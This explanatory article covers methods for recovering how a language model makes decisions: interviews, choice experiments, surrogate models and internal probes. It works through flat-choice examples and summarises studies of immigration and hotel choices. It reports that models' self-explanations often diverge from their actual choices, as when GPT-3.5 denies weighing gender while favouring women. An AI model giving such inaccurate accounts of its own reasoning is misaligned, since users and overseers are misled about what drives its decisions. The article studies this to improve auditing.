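# Recovering how a trained AI model decides: interviews, choice experiments and internal probes

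## What is being recovered, and where the methods come from

A language model is a program that continues text. Someone choosing between two flats can paste in the listings, ask which one to take, and get a recommendation with reasons. Recovering how the model decides means reconstructing the rule behind such recommendations well enough to predict the next one and, where possible, to know what causes it. The same task arises when a model approves loans, ranks job applicants or suggests diagnoses, where a wrong idea of the rule can do more harm.

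The flats differ in rent, travel time to work, floor area and daylight. Any such feature that an investigator can vary and that may affect the decision is an *attribute*. An *attribute weight* is how strongly a change in one attribute shifts the choice, as estimated from many choices. For example, if cutting a flat's rent by €100 wins it as many extra recommendations as cutting the travel time by ten minutes, the two changes weigh the same. A *cutoff* is a value at which one attribute decides the choice regardless of the others, such as a travel time beyond which the model never recommends a flat. Criteria can also apply in order, with rent ruling out flats before floor area counts. The criteria, with their weights, cutoffs and order, make up the *decision structure* in so far as they predict the decisions. A decision structure belongs to a *domain*, a bounded family of cases to which one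 kind of decision applies, here choosing between two flats. The same weights may not hold for choosing between two houses, let alone between two tenants.

An investigator tests a proposed decision structure by building a *surrogate model*, a simple model such as a regression or a decision tree that imitates the system's decisions. Its *fidelity* is the share of new cases on which it gives the same decision as the system. A surrogate that picks the same flat as the language model in 170 of 200 new pairs of flats has a fidelity of 85 percent. This figure needs to be compared with the fidelity of simpler surrogates. If the language model takes the cheaper flat in 160 of those pairs, the rule "take the cheaper flat" already has a fidelity of 80 percent.

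In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes at a low, medium or high level. Their surrogate models matched 80.4 percent of the choices on new problems, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They call the result an "operational reconstruction" and do not claim to have reached the ground truth.

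Nobody can look up the decision structure directly. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure has the network predict each next word or word fragment in enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Further rounds adjust them again, using sample answers and ratings of answers. No programmer enters a value for a ten-minute walk to the station. The way the network handles rent and travel time is a by-product of these adjustments, spread over numbers that carry no labels.

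### Three sources of evidence

An investigator can ask the model how it decides, watch what it chooses, or measure what happens inside it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) compare studying choices to a psychologist's behavioural experiments, and studying internal workings to recording from single neurons. They point out that people usually learn about one another's motives by asking.

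A model's *self-report* is what it says about how it decides. It is easy to obtain and can bring up attributes the investigator had not thought of varying, such as a noisy courtyard. But the training text is full of people explaining why they took a flat, so a model can compose a sensible account that has nothing to do with its choice. Plunkett and colleagues designed a test in which a model could not rely on common sense. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, on the choices of 100 invented characters. Each character was shopping for a different kind of thing and had random weights on five attributes, so one looking for a flat was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

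When the researchers then asked for the weights, the two models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their choices, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the original models, without the special training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. So a self-report can contain information about a decision structure and still get much of the detail wrong. The researchers asked each question in a *fresh context*, a new conversation in which the model cannot see its earlier answers. Otherwise the model could have inferred its weights from its own choices, as an outside observer could.

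In a *choice experiment*, the investigator systematically varies the attributes of a set of cases and infers the rule behind the decisions. If only the rent changes between two versions of a case and the recommendation reliably flips, the rent made the difference. The investigator can't measure the effect of anything the experiment holds constant, so if every flat has a lift, the choices can't show whether lifts matter. Researchers can also combine choices with self-reports. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) ran a choice experiment on immigration cases with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and interviewed both models. The researchers asked the models to rank the applicants' attributes by importance, then to rank the levels within each attribute, and finally to explain two cases from the experiment.

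Evidence from inside the network consists of *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *probe*, a small model trained to read a piece of information from the activations, may show that they contain the travel time, but the network may not use that information to make its choice. An *attribution* calculates how much each part of the listing contributed to the output. Investigators can also alter the activations to see whether the recommendation changes. This requires access to the network itself, and many commercial developers give outsiders access only to the answers.

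### Different rules, same decisions

Several decision rules may fit the results of even a large and careful choice experiment. For example, a weighing rule might add €10 to a flat's monthly rent for every minute of travel to work and pick the flat with the lower total. A cutoff rule might discard any flat more than 40 minutes from work and pick the cheaper of those that remain.

| Pair | Flat A | Flat B | Weighing rule | Cutoff rule |
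|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €900, 30 min | €1,000, 25 min | A | A |
| 2 | €800, 55 min | €1,000, 30 min | B | B |
| 3 | €1,100, 20 min | €1,000, 25 min | B | B |
| 4 | €900, 35 min | €850, 60 min | A | A |
| 5 | €700, 45 min | €1,000, 30 min | A | B |

The two rules agree on the first four pairs, so on those pairs a surrogate built on either rule would show perfect fidelity to a model that followed the other. They disagree on pair 5, where flat A is very cheap but slightly too far out. The weighing rule gives €1,150 for flat A and €1,300 for flat B, so flat A wins because of the saving in rent. The cutoff rule eliminates flat A before rent is compared. Testing a thousand more pairs on which the rules agree would not show which one the model follows. An investigator would have no reason to construct a pair like the fifth without first thinking of the rival rule.

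Sometimes a rule about the order of the listings fits the recommendations as well as a rule about the flats themselves. If the cheaper flat comes first in every test listing, "take the first flat" and "take the cheaper flat" predict the recommendations equally well. Someone who only wants to predict the next recommendation from the same website can use either rule. A landlord deciding whether to lower the rent needs to know whether price or position causes the recommendation, and swapping the order of the listings will show which. Freedman and Toni built this swap into their experiment by showing each profile equally often as option A and as option B.

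Their results also show that a surrogate can predict a model's choices without agreeing with the model about what caused them. The surrogate predicted 80.4 percent of the choices, but the attribute that contributed most in the surrogate was the one the model named as most important only 61.0 percent of the time. Where they disagree, either could be wrong, because the surrogate's ranking of causes is itself an inference.

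Some rules agree on every possible case, so no choice experiment can reveal which one a program is running. For example, one program might compute the two totals of the weighing rule and compare them. Another might calculate the differences in rent and travel time, then check whether the cheaper flat saves more than €10 for each extra minute.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine discussed this problem in grammar. He imagined Danish schoolboys learning English, half from one system of rules and half from another, where both systems allow exactly the same sentences. For Quine, a system *fits* speech if it describes it truly, and *guides* speech if it helps cause it. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the half who learned it. Quine also required that a speaker guided by a rule know the rule and be able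 to state it.

Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers follow rules they cannot state, and that the grammarian has to find the right ones. Quine asked what evidence could favour one set of unconscious rules over an equivalent set. He argued that asking the speakers would not help, because the question relies on the notion that still lacks a test. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but disagrees with it.

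Whoever won that debate, the same difficulty arises when someone asks a language model how heavily it weighs rent and it answers "40 percent." Until the figure can be checked against the model's choices or activations, nobody knows what it measures. Quine looked for the missing evidence in further dispositions to behave. With a neural network, an investigator can also intervene in the computation, which may distinguish two rules that always produce the same choices.

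### Methods made for people

Interviewing people to recover their decision rules was once a standard step in building AI. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were programs that reasoned with the knowledge of human specialists, mostly in the form of if–then rules, which developers first had to get from the specialists. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disorders, whose rules came from an expert physiologist and appeared in no medical textbook of the time.

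Putting specialist knowledge into a program was slow work. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by builders of the chemistry program DENDRAL, describes it as a bottleneck from the start. In the earliest version, even the atomic weight of carbon was written into a function, which the programmers had to rewrite whenever they added an element. Still, these engineers had one advantage over anyone who questions a language model today, because they only needed rules that worked. A rule that gave good diagnoses only had to fit, in Quine's terms, so it was a success even if the physiologist had never reasoned that way.

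Psychologists, meanwhile, had begun to doubt that people can say what guides their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it.

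Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their decisions by judging which causes are plausible, not by consulting a memory of how they decided. One of their experiments supports this. Readers of an excerpt from a John Updike novel said that a passage about a baby's messy crib had made the excerpt more moving, although people found it just as moving without the passage. Readers who had seen only the shorter version predicted the same effect, so evidently people could give this explanation without having read the passage.

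The two psychologists acknowledged limits to their case. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The psychologists also expected reports to be accurate when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible.

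People can report fairly accurately how they choose between homes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave participants 100 choices between homes with nine attributes each, then asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the choices at an average of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another; for films the average was 0.57. Only 40 percent of participants weighed all the attributes and added the results, as much earlier research had assumed everyone did. Participants also described their own decisions more accurately than observers who had seen the same choices and were offered money for accuracy, which suggests some real introspection beyond good guesses about plausible causes.

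How much an interview reveals about a person's decisions depends on what the interviewer asks about. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults gave a one-hour interview to a language model and then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. No part of the transcripts helped a model predict those answers reliably better than it could with no information about the person. The researchers conclude that such interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies". The study had so few participants that it could have missed a small benefit, but the result favours interviews that focus on particular decisions, like those the anthropologist Christina Gladwin turned into decision trees.

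Another anthropologist, Genevieve Bell, used a keynote in New York, *Artificial intelligence* (Bell, 2016), to propose interviewing AI itself. Boing Boing's *An ethnographic interview with an AI* reported her proposal as a way of doing fieldwork on AI. Conffab's *Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript of a 2017 version of the talk, shows what she meant. Bell took three kinds of question from a 1979 book by the ethnographer James Spradley: descriptive questions, which let people present their world in their own words; structural questions, about how they organise it; and contrast questions, about how they differ from others. She asked these questions of artificial intelligence as a cultural idea and answered them herself, from the history of the name to the field's origins at a 1956 conference.

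No trained model took part. The example in Bell's talk that comes closest to recovering a decision rule involved no interview either. She said Volvo had modelled roadside danger on caribou, and that the model worked well enough for cows, deer and moose but failed when test cars in Australia met kangaroos, which move on two legs.

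## Interviewing the model about how it decides

### Decision trees from interviews with people

Christina Gladwin's interviews, unlike Bell's, dealt with a single decision the interviewee had already made. Her 1989 manual, *Ethnographic Decision Tree Modeling*, explains how to turn such interviews into a tree of yes-or-no questions that predicts what other people will do. The manual's extended example is how students decide whether to buy a dormitory meal plan (Spinuzzi, 2021, *Readings :: Ethnographic Decision Tree Modeling*).

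The interviewer asks each student what they did and why, then asks contrast questions such as "Why did you cook for yourself instead of buying the meal plan?" A student might answer that she gets back from work after the dining hall closes. That gives the interviewer a criterion, "Can she be there at mealtimes?", which stays in the student's own terms but can be answered yes or no. When the criteria account for her decision, the interviewer draws a decision tree for her alone.

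Next the interviewer merges the individual trees into a composite. Gladwin says to do this logically "while preserving the ethnographic validity of each individual decision model". The composite should therefore still lead each student who supplied a tree to her own decision, for her own reasons. If one student skipped the plan because of her working hours and another because of the price, the composite needs both questions, and the interviewer has to decide which comes first. Spinuzzi notes that merging the trees takes a lot of craft and tacit knowledge.

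Gladwin deliberately left scores and overall rankings out of the tree because she held that people choosing among alternatives pick one without ranking the rest. For example, a student who can never get to the dining hall in time has no reason to compare prices. The finished tree can also be written as if–then rules for an expert system, which is what the engineers of the 1970s wanted when they questioned physiologists.

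The last step is to test the tree on new people. Researchers typically work with 20 to 60 interviewees and use separate groups to build and test the tree. They ask each new person the tree's questions, follow the answers to a decision, and measure the tree's fidelity by comparing that decision with what the person did. Gladwin allowed between a few weeks and two years for the fieldwork and up to six months for the testing.

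The test depends on knowing what people really did. Spinuzzi's main worry is that the method seems to rely on interviews alone, so the tree describes what people say or reconstruct about their decisions. McGuire (1984), in *Recycling*, interviewed 73 households about their recycling and also analysed the newspapers and aluminium cans they threw away. Their answers were inconsistent with what they did. A tree for recycling could therefore match every answer in a second round of interviews and still fail to predict what people recycle.

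With a language model this particular problem disappears, because the investigator can have it make the decision and record the result.

### An interview protocol for a model

Other parts of Gladwin's procedure need more work. *Data Management and Analysis Methods* (2000), a handbook chapter on analysing texts, lists among its material people's narratives about getting divorced, surviving hand-to-hand combat or trying to quit smoking, all events the tellers had lived through. A model in a fresh context has no flat hunt to look back on, so it can only invent an answer to "how did you choose your last flat?" The investigator first has to show the model two listings and get a recommendation, then ask about that recommendation. The model's explanation may still be a guess, but it will concern a decision that took place.

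The steps below are a proposal based on the known weaknesses of interviews with people. Trials on language models may show that some steps matter more than others.

The investigator first defines the domain by writing down what stays the same in every case. For the flats, this could be a single tenant who works in the city centre and can afford either flat, with listings that give only rent, travel time, floor area and daylight. The wording of the request should match what real users send. If the domain is too wide, the model will answer that it depends on whether the tenant has children or a car. That is a sensible reply to a vague question, but the investigator can't draw a decision tree from it. It is better to start with a narrow domain, since the investigator can widen it later and see which criteria still apply.

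The next task is to get the model to name its criteria without suggesting any. An open question such as "Which flat do you recommend, and what made the difference?" does this, whereas "How important was the rent?" suggests a criterion. To test how easily the model accepts suggestions, the interviewer can ask about a feature that should not matter, such as the listing's reference number. If the model never mentions the reference number unprompted but gives it some importance when asked, its other answers to direct questions are suspect too. It therefore helps to record which criteria the model named before the interviewer mentioned them.

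Even an open question can get a list of factors that any housing guide would mention. To check for this, an interviewer can ask the same model, in a fresh context, what people generally consider when choosing a flat. If the two lists match, the interview has produced no evidence about this model's own rule. The list may still be right, since a model can decide by the standard factors, but the interview alone can't show that it does. Nisbett and Wilson used the same reasoning in their experiment with the passage about the crib.

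To make the questions concrete, the investigator shows the model listings for two flats that differ only in one attribute, such as daylight, and asks for a recommendation and a reason. The investigator then repeats the question with the listings in the opposite order. It is a clear sign of failure if the recommendation follows the listing's position, or if the model gives a reason that cannot be right, such as a better layout when the layouts are the same.

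Such pairs show whether an attribute matters and in which direction, but they can't reveal a cutoff. If two flats differ only in travel time, a model that prefers short journeys will recommend the nearer one whether the other is 35 or 55 minutes away. To find a cutoff, the investigator has to give the distant flat some advantage, such as a lower rent, and lengthen the journey step by step until the recommendation changes. The investigator then has to repeat the series with a larger discount. If the recommendation now changes at a longer travel time, the model is trading rent against travel time, and the apparent cutoff was only the point where the longer journey outweighed the first discount. To find exceptions, the investigator should ask the model directly whether there is a flat it would recommend even though it is too far away, then test any exception it gives with a pair of listings.

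The investigator should repeat the interview in fresh contexts, because later answers in one long conversation may just follow the earlier ones. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The investigator should therefore repeat some questions word for word and reword others. If the criteria change between identical questions, the answers are unstable. If they change only when the wording does, the answers depend partly on how the question is phrased. Gladwin's fieldwork could take two years, but a hundred interviews with a model may take an afternoon, so there is little reason to rely on one.

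The next step is coding, which means translating the answers into a fixed set of criteria. "Good location" could mean a short journey, a quiet street or shops nearby, so the investigator can ask which change to the listing would reverse the recommendation, or leave the phrase out of the tree. Two people should code the same transcripts separately. Where they disagree, the phrase is probably too vague to predict anything. The investigator should also set a rule in advance for including a criterion, such as requiring that it appear in most interviews or hold up in a pair of listings.

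If two students give Gladwin different criteria, they may simply decide differently, and the composite tree can include both sets of criteria. Two interviews with the same model describe a single network, so any difference between them needs another explanation. It could come from chance, from the wording, or from a criterion that applies only in some cases and happened not to come up. Merging the trees at this point would hide the discrepancy, so it's better to construct a pair of flats on which the trees disagree and see which flat the model recommends. Once the composite is finished, the investigator stops changing it and tests it on new pairs.

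### The flats, worked through

The data in this example are invented. An investigator interviews a model three times about pairs of flats for the single tenant described above, each time in a fresh context and with differently worded questions. Each interview produces one tree.

| Interview | Rules out a flat if the journey exceeds | Then recommends | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 minutes | the cheaper flat | none |
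| 2 | 40 minutes | the cheaper flat | a bright flat over a dark one if it costs at most €100 more |
| 3 | 45 minutes | the cheaper flat | the larger flat if the rents differ by less than €50 |

The three agree on the basic order, travel time and then rent. To find the cutoff, the investigator has the model choose between a €1,000 flat that is 30 minutes from work and an €850 flat farther away, then lengthens the journey from the cheaper flat step by step. The model switches its recommendation to the nearer flat once that journey takes just over 45 minutes, so the investigator sets the cutoff in the tree at 45 minutes.

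Daylight came up in only one interview, so the investigator asks the model, in five fresh contexts, to recommend either a dark flat at €850 or an otherwise identical bright one at €930. The model recommends the bright flat each time, and the investigator keeps daylight as an exception. The investigator is less careful with floor area, and only checks that the model recommends the larger of two flats with the same rent. It does, so the investigator keeps floor area as an exception too.

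The composite tree asks up to three questions:

1. Is exactly one of the flats more than 45 minutes from work? If so, take the other one.
2. If not, is the dearer flat bright and the cheaper one dark, with at most €100 between them? If so, take the bright one.
3. If not, do the rents differ by less than €50? If so, take the larger flat. Otherwise take the cheaper one.

The investigator decides the order of the second and third questions. No interview covered a choice between a small bright flat and a large dark one that costs €30 less.

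The investigator now tests the tree on 20 new pairs. It predicts 15 of the recommendations, a fidelity of 75 percent. The simpler rule "take the cheaper flat" predicts 13.

| What settles the pair in the tree | Pairs | Tree correct | "Take the cheaper flat" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey over 45 minutes | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Daylight | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor area | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rent | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 13 |

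Most of the tree's 15 correct predictions out of 20 are for pairs that any rule about rent would get right. The tree and the simple rule make different predictions for only 12 pairs. The tree is right on seven of those and the simple rule on five, a difference that could easily be luck. With only 20 pairs tested, the tree's fidelity on other pairs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent.

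The errors are more useful than the total. In both travel-time errors, the model recommended the more distant flat, which was more than €300 cheaper. In one, it chose a flat 48 minutes away for €720 over one 25 minutes away for €1,050. The investigator had located the cutoff with a discount of €150 and never tried a larger one. So the model may have no cutoff and may instead be trading minutes against euros, like the weighing rule in the earlier table of five pairs. The two floor-area errors have a similar origin. A preference for the larger flat at equal rent doesn't imply that the model will still recommend it when it costs €40 more.

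An investigator could add a fourth question to the tree and raise the score to 17 or 18. But those 20 pairs would then have helped build the tree, so testing the new version would require a new set of pairs.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on immigration cases

*Digital Gatekeepers* combines an interview with a much larger set of choices. It reuses a 2015 experiment in which Hainmueller and Hopkins asked people to act as US immigration officials and choose between two applicants. Nine attributes described each applicant, including education, profession, country of origin and employment plans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each made 10,000 such choices. The interview then covered the same nine attributes and two of the cases. Both model versions date from 2023 and 2024, and the results describe only those models.

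The models' interview answers about employment matched their choices. Employment plans influenced both models' choices more than any other attribute, and GPT-3.5's stated reason in its interview was that a job offer shows the applicant can support themselves. Suppose two applicants differ only in that one has a contract with an American employer and the other plans to look for work on arrival. The estimates imply that GPT-4 would choose the one with the contract about 99% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 91%, and the human participants about 65%. Both the interview answers and the choices also favoured doctors, nurses and other highly trained professionals over waiters and janitors.

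In one of the two cases that the models had to explain, the choice was between a gardener from China, who had spoken through an interpreter and had once visited on a tourist visa, and a child care provider from the Philippines, who spoke fluent English and had once entered the country illegally. GPT-4 chose the gardener and gave her legal entry as the main reason. This fits its 10,000 choices, in which it almost always rejected applicants who had entered without authorisation.

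GPT-3.5 chose the child care provider, citing her English, profession and experience. The published estimates for GPT-3.5 also favour her when added up, and those three attributes are the ones that clearly count in her favour. Her illegal entry and lack of schooling count substantially against her in the estimates. The explanation therefore correctly identified the attributes in her favour, though one case is weak evidence.

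The self-report went wrong on gender. GPT-3.5 answered that gender should not influence immigration decisions and that choosing on that basis would be discrimination. Yet both models favoured women. If a man and a woman were otherwise identical, GPT-3.5 would choose the woman about 58 times in 100 and GPT-4 about 63 times. In the interview, GPT-3.5 had stated a norm, and a reader who took it as the decision rule would have left gender out of the tree.

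The interview suggested a bias between countries that mostly did not appear in the models' choices. Both models rated Germany and France favourably and Poland lower, and GPT-4 suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional security checks. In its choices, however, GPT-4 slightly favoured Iraqi and Polish applicants over comparable French ones. GPT-3.5's choices were closer to its ratings, with Germany at the top and Somalia at the bottom, but it also preferred Polish applicants to French ones. The researchers take the ratings as evidence that the models judge applicants by stereotype. The ratings do show how the models rank countries when asked, but GPT-4's ranking, at least, is a poor guide to which applicants it admits.

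The interviews did bring up two possible exceptions that the analysis of the choices had missed. GPT-3.5 suggested that earlier visits to the United States might count against a person fleeing persecution, because they could have asked for asylum on one of those trips. GPT-4 suggested that education should matter less for people whose work doesn't require it. In both cases, one attribute changes the meaning of another, which is the kind of exception Gladwin's method is meant to find. The researchers had estimated the effect of each attribute on its own, so they couldn't confirm or refute these exceptions from their results. They recommend testing them in future work.

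The interview has some gaps compared with the protocol above. The ranking question named the nine attributes, so it could not reveal any others the models used. The researchers do not report rewording the questions or repeating the interview, so it is unclear whether the rankings were stable. They illustrate the agreement between the interview and the choices with quotations but do not measure it. The models also explained themselves at length in a chat window but made each of the 10,000 choices in a single word, which could account for some of the disagreement.

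### Traits and decision policies

An interview can also fail because it covers the wrong topic. Su and colleagues interviewed people, then had GPT-5 predict their answers to the dilemmas. GPT-5 got 40.0 percent right with the full transcript of a person's interview and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have scored 40.7 percent. If the transcripts did help and the study missed it, the gain is unlikely to be larger than about three percentage points.

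The researchers wanted to know whether the transcripts lacked the necessary information or GPT-5 had overlooked or misread it. They had Claude Opus 5.5 review 453 wrong predictions. In 85 percent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. It knew the right answers, which could have affected its judgement, so in a second round it saw only the transcripts and the questions. It found relevant material for 52 percent of the 782 combinations of person and question, but most of it was weak, and only nine combinations had an explicit statement about that kind of situation. Where there was relevant material, the option that material favoured was the person's answer 35 percent of the time, while the most common answer was right in 48 percent of the same cases.

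The follow-up questions did, however, make it easier to guess a person's type on the Myers–Briggs personality test. Two guesses included the right type for 54 percent of the participants, compared with 33 percent from the ten opening questions alone. Su and colleagues conclude from this contrast that such interviews elicit traits and not decision policies. People had described their values, fears and ways of coping, but someone who says they value loyalty has not said whether they would report a friend, or what would change their mind. The Myers–Briggs result comes from a small number of people who reported their own types, and the researchers treat it only as supporting evidence. No human checked the labels, although a second model from a different developer agreed with most of them.

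It is uncertain whether this carries over to models, since none were interviewed. The dilemmas were also varied and deliberately hard, each with its own conflict of values, whereas the flat interviews ask about a single repeated decision, so they should have a better chance of working. But the basic problem applies to models too. If a model describes its approach as "balancing cost and convenience", we still can't tell which of two flats it will recommend, because that description fits almost any rule.

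Su and colleagues suggest asking short questions about situations with the same structure as the decisions to be predicted. Their data suggest that a small step in this direction may not help. Twenty-six of the participants also answered four fixed questions on topics such as a forced compromise or a rule they had once broken. GPT-5 cited these answers more often than the answers to the interviewer's improvised follow-ups, but its predictions were no better with them. The researchers think the questions have to be even closer to the actual decisions. For the flats, that means asking about pairs of listings, and an interview made up mostly of such questions is already a small choice experiment.

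Their second round of checking is also worth copying. Before the test, a reader who has not seen any of the model's recommendations reads the transcripts and records which flat they suggest the model would recommend in each new pair, or that they suggest neither. If these records predict the model's recommendations no better than the rule "take the cheaper flat", a more elaborate decision tree based on the same transcripts is unlikely to help.

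## Estimating the decision rule from the model's choices

The cases in a choice experiment limit how good the estimated rule can be, even if the experiment collects thousands of decisions.

### Designing the experiment

Suppose an investigator wants to know how a model weighs rent, commute, daylight and quiet when choosing between flats. Each attribute gets three levels, such as rents of €1,100, €1,000 and €900. The investigator codes the levels as −1, 0 and 1, so that a higher number is always better for the tenant. Combining the levels of the four attributes gives 81 possible flats and 3,240 possible pairs.

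In real listings, central flats tend to cost more. A model that chose only by rent would therefore often recommend remote flats and appear to prefer long commutes. In the experiment, the investigator varies rent and location independently, so that cheap flats are central as often as they are remote. This separates the effect of rent from the effect of the commute.

In 1,215 of the 3,240 pairs, one flat is at least as good as the other on every attribute. Almost any sensible rule picks that flat, so these pairs can't distinguish one rule from another. Freedman and Toni used only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute. A few one-sided pairs are still worth adding as a check, because a model that often picks the worse flat probably isn't using the listings.

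As in the interviews, the investigator shows each pair in both orders to detect any effect of position. Freedman and Toni also varied the order of the attributes within each option, so that no attribute benefited from always being listed first. With two attribute orders and two positions, each problem became four prompts. But option A always came first, so their experiment could not separate the effect of being first from the effect of the letter A. Separating them would require some prompts that list option B first.

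Adding an irrelevant control attribute tests whether the method finds effects where there should be none. In two versions of their drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced the durability of the drug's effect with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. These attributes came out as the main influence in only 1.1 to 1.6 percent of cases. A much higher figure would have cast doubt on the other weights too.

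Repeating each prompt in a fresh context protects against reading too much into one answer. A model that picks flat A three times out of three probably has a stronger preference than one that picks it only twice. For each problem, Freedman and Toni collected twelve answers, three to each of the four prompts. Two answers to the same problem agreed only 73.3 percent of the time on average, so no surrogate model that uses only the attributes could have predicted all of them.

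Finally, the investigator holds back some cases for testing, because a surrogate can fit chance patterns in the data it was built on. Freedman and Toni fitted each surrogate to 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. They divided the data by problem because the test would be too easy if the surrogate were fitted to one version of a pair and tested on the swapped version.

### Fitting a weighted sum

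The simplest surrogate adds up the differences between the two options, each multiplied by its weight:

logit P(A) = b0 + w1 × d1 + w2 × d2 + …

P(A) is the probability that the model picks option A, each d is A's level minus B's level on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. If A always comes first, b0 is the position bias. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, 1 gives 0.73, and 2 gives 0.88. A fitting program searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

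In an invented example, the estimated weights are 1.2 for rent, 0.8 for the commute, 0.3 for daylight and 0.1 for quiet, with a position bias of 0.2 in favour of the flat shown first. If a flat is one level better than its rival on rent, two levels worse on the commute and equal on the rest, these differences contribute 1 × 1.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.4.

| Position of this flat | Sum | Probability that the model picks it |
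|---|---|---|
| First | −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Second | −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 | 0.35 |

Moving the flat to second place lowers its probability of being chosen by ten percentage points, although the flat itself hasn't changed. If the same flat were also two levels brighter, the sum would rise by 0.6, and the probability would be 0.60 in first place and 0.50 in second. So even an attribute with a small weight can decide a close choice.

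A single weight is hard to interpret. The weight of rent would be larger if the rent levels were €200 apart instead of €100. If the model answered more consistently, all the weights would grow by the same factor, but the ratios between them would not change. One level of rent counts as much as one and a half levels of commute, so with rent levels €100 apart, a one-level improvement in the commute is worth 0.8 / 1.2 × €100, or about €67 a month. A one-level improvement in daylight is worth €25. Economists call such an amount *willingness to pay*.

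### What language models would pay for a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated how much models acting as travel assistants were willing to pay for features of a hotel room. They took the room attributes from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues, who had measured what guests would pay at a hotel in Hong Kong. Each room had a view of the city or the harbour, was on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and was priced between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. It could also come with access to the hotel club, alcohol in the free mini bar, a smartphone for the guest and free cancellation. The researchers split all 480 possible rooms into 240 random pairs and had each model choose one room from every pair on behalf of a user.

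The method failed with four smaller models. Llama 3.2 3B always took the first room. In other cases, the weighted sum explained little, or its weights implied that the model preferred higher prices. The researchers report results for three larger models, shown here in Hong Kong dollars per night:

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
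| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in mini bar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued club access and free cancellation much more than the guests did, and valued the view less. Reusens and colleagues use the guests' figures only to judge how large the models' estimates are. A traveller who doesn't care about harbour views has no reason to want an assistant that pays HK$771 for one.

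Some of the estimates changed considerably when the researchers swapped the two rooms in every pair. The value of the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o, fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama, and barely changed for Gemini. The published weights also imply that Llama's position bias was large. Being listed first was worth about HK$960 in the original order, nearly twice as much as the harbour view.

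The estimated values also depended on how the prompts described an attribute. The original prompts mentioned the club's breakfast and its evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers mentioned only club access, its estimated value fell by almost half on average. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's estimated value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. An attribute's weight is therefore specific to how the attribute is described. The researchers point out that a hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions.

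Information about the user changed the estimates most. When the prompt included three earlier decisions in which the user had always chosen the more expensive room, the estimated value of club access rose to 6.4 times its original level for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and about 10 times for Gemini. Three examples of cheap choices generally lowered the estimates. A single example of a cheap choice had mixed effects. For GPT-4o, one meant to be especially clear raised the estimated value of everything except the mini bar.

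The researchers also described the user as a business traveller whose company pays for everything, or as a student who wants to travel as cheaply as possible. For the business traveller, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562 a night, in an experiment where no room cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate is this high because it was calculated by dividing by a price weight close to zero. It shows that price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, but it is not a plausible valuation of club access. When the researchers combined the business traveller with three expensive choices, Gemini's price weight changed sign, which made the willingness-to-pay estimates meaningless.

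When choosing for the student, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. No set of weights fits these choices best, because increasing the price weight always improves the fit slightly. The rule "take the cheaper room" describes them completely. The other two models also took the cheaper room in more than 95 percent of the pairs, so their estimates depend on a handful of exceptions. Some estimates were negative, including one implying that Llama would pay HK$190 to avoid the club.

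These shifts may be what a user wants from an assistant, but anyone trying to recover the decision structure needs to treat choosing for a student and choosing for a business traveller as separate domains, each with its own weights. Reusens and colleagues held back no pairs for testing because they wanted to explain existing choices, not predict new ones. Their measure of fit, which is highest for Gemini and lowest for Llama, was calculated on the same pairs used to estimate the weights, so the fidelity of these surrogates on new pairs is unknown.

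### When a weighted sum fails

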